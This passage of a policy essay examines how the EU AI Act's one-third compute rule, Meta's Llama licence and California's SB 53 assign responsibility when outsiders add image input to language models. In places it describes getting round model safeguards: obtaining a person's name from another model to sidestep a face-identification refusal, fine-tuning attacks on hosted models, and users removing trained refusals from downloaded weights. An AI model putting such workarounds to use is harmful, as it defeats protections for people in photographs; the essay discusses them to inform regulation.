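The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the compute threshold as a way to support innovation. The Commission wants most people who fine-tune a model to be free of a provider's duties, and it limits the duties of those who cross the threshold mainly to documenting their changes and the data they added. It accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today but expects more to do so as developers spend more compute on them.

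The Commission also expects, reasonably, that any model modified with that much compute will have changed significantly. A model modified with less may have changed significantly too, and the Commission doesn't claim otherwise. The guidelines aren't binding, the one-third figure is only an indication, and each case needs its own assessment. A regulator could argue that a text-only model's capabilities have changed significantly once it can answer questions about photographs.

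That argument would still surprise a small developer, because the Commission's FAQ describes using more than a third of the compute as the specific circumstance in which someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report in The Stack, summarises the guidelines in the same way.

It is also unclear how to count borrowed parts. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into a model, but it doesn't explain how this applies to an outsider who borrows an encoder. Depending on what is counted, the same small projector could be a trivial change or one of the largest modifications on record. The Kimi team used about 1.2 × 10²² operations to train its encoder before the joint run, roughly 600 times as many as Baseten's first stage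 used. Adding the whole joint run, which continued to update the encoder, would bring the total close to a third of 10²⁵.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The training-compute threshold for general-purpose models was still 10²³ FLOP that month, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

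### What excluding a territory does to responsibility

The guidelines also affect restrictions like Meta's. If a developer first supplies a model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the developer is normally still the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, including its use inside other companies' products, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

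Meta's clause doesn't go that far. According to its FAQ, companies outside the EU may sell products containing the multimodal models in the EU. Under the Commission's test, Meta would probably remain the provider of those models even though it refuses to license them to EU companies.

Llama's licence probably fails to qualify for the open-source exemptions too. The European Commission lists limits based on user numbers among the terms that disqualify a licence, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.2 came out need separate permission from Meta. The Commission also allows developers to check who is downloading a model only if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

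### Counting the total in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company can't stay under the limit by dividing its training into stages. The EU also counts cumulative compute, and presumes that a model has systemic risk if the total exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

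A model above the compute limit stays above it when its developer adds image input, however little compute that takes. The developer must also publish a new report before releasing a substantially modified version. This requirement covers low-compute additions better than the one-third rule does, although the developer has to judge what counts as substantial. The law requires the report to list the languages a model supports and its kinds of output, but not its kinds of input.

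Cumulative counting prevents a company from avoiding SB 53's compute limit by splitting up its own training, but it does much less about outsiders. The law puts its duties on people who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the limit. Someone who downloads a finished model and spends $20 training a projector to add vision has not used that much, because the original developer's compute doesn't count toward their total.

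The limit of 10²⁶ operations is also too high to cover many of the models that outsiders can modify. Kimi K2.5's text pretraining and joint training together took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the limit.

### Holding image input back in a hosted service

A company has more control over a model when it keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users only send requests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model could accept images, but OpenAI let the public send it only text. The company first offered image input to a single partner, an app for blind people called Be My Eyes, and began giving it to paying ChatGPT users that September. One of OpenAI's concerns was that the model could recognise people's faces, so it trained the model to refuse most requests to identify someone from a photograph.

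Nobody outside OpenAI could have trained a projector for GPT-4, as Baseten did for GLM-5.2. Training a projector requires putting image vectors into the language model's input and carrying the error signal back through its layers. A service that accepts and returns only text allows neither step. Users couldn't use a finished projector either, because they would have no way to send its vectors to the model.

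Users who can't send images to a model can still send it descriptions of them. Huang and colleagues greatly improved GPT-4o's answers to questions about images by giving it another model's descriptions. A company that withholds image input therefore keeps the model from using whatever a description leaves out, such as fine detail or the exact layout of a diagram, but users can still have the model reason about what the picture shows.

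The limit on identifying people is similarly easy to avoid. A user can get the name from another model and then ask the hosted model about that person. Baseten's GLM-5.2 named Stephen Hawking in about a quarter of attempts, and a search engine might do better. OpenAI's limit is still worthwhile because it keeps the company's own product from being a convenient face-recognition tool for many millions of people, but it can't prevent someone from being identified in a photograph by other means.

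Meta's policy for Llama similarly forbids using the models to infer private information about people, including their identity, without the legal right to do so. But Meta confirms in its FAQ that it can't see the inputs or outputs of downloaded models. OpenAI can train its model to refuse, watch for misuse, close accounts and tighten the limit later. Once someone has downloaded Llama, Meta has to rely on the contract and on any trained refusals the user hasn't removed.

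A company that hosts a model loses some control over the model's behaviour if customers can fine-tune it through the service, as the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. But hosting does make responsibility clearer. The European Commission notes that when customers fine-tune a hosted model, who controls the weights may help decide whether the customer or the original provider has modified it.

### Responsibility and delay

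The best argument for the one-third rule is that, even if it prevents nothing, it determines who has to do the paperwork. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Demanding all of this from a hobbyist with a small project would be disproportionate and would discourage many of the people who find faults in open models. The amount of training is a sensible measure for these duties because a small modification usually involves little new data to report.

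The amount of training used to modify a model is a poor measure of the risk it adds, but the Commission's reasoning partly addresses this problem. The Commission makes those who modify a model with a lot of training responsible for systemic risk because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what they will do. By the same logic, the original provider should foresee smaller changes, and adding image input to a popular text-only model is among the easiest to foresee. On this reading, a company releasing the weights of a model with systemic risk should consider what the model could do with images, even if the company ships it without vision, though the Commission doesn't state this outright. Nobody has a comparable duty for models below the systemic-risk level.

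The other defence of restrictions is that they delay use. GPT-4's image input reached ordinary users about six months after OpenAI announced it. Outsiders built LLaVA in the meantime, but on a much weaker language model. OpenAI used the delay to try image input with a limited group and to train refusals. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b as a text-only model, a capable vision version appeared three weeks later. Meta's clause caused no delay, because the Italian researchers had already attached an encoder to Llama 3.1. Withholding a modality can delay its use by months when the weights are private, but a company that publishes the weights has little control over the timing.

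Access restrictions work partly because many people use whatever is easiest to download, and because a European company with lawyers will obey Meta's licence even if nobody would catch it breaking the terms. Few of these users are the people a safety rule is meant to stop. A licence or a blocked download is unlikely to deter someone who intends to misuse a model, and that person can get the same weights from a copy hosted elsewhere.

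The Commission could improve its rule without lowering the compute threshold for everyone. The underlying test already refers to a significant change in capabilities, so the Commission could list a new kind of input as an example of such a change, only for models with systemic risk. The rule would still apply to hobbyists who attach a projector to a very large open model. If the original provider were responsible for testing with images, and later modifiers were asked only to say what they added, the company best able to do the work would do most of it.
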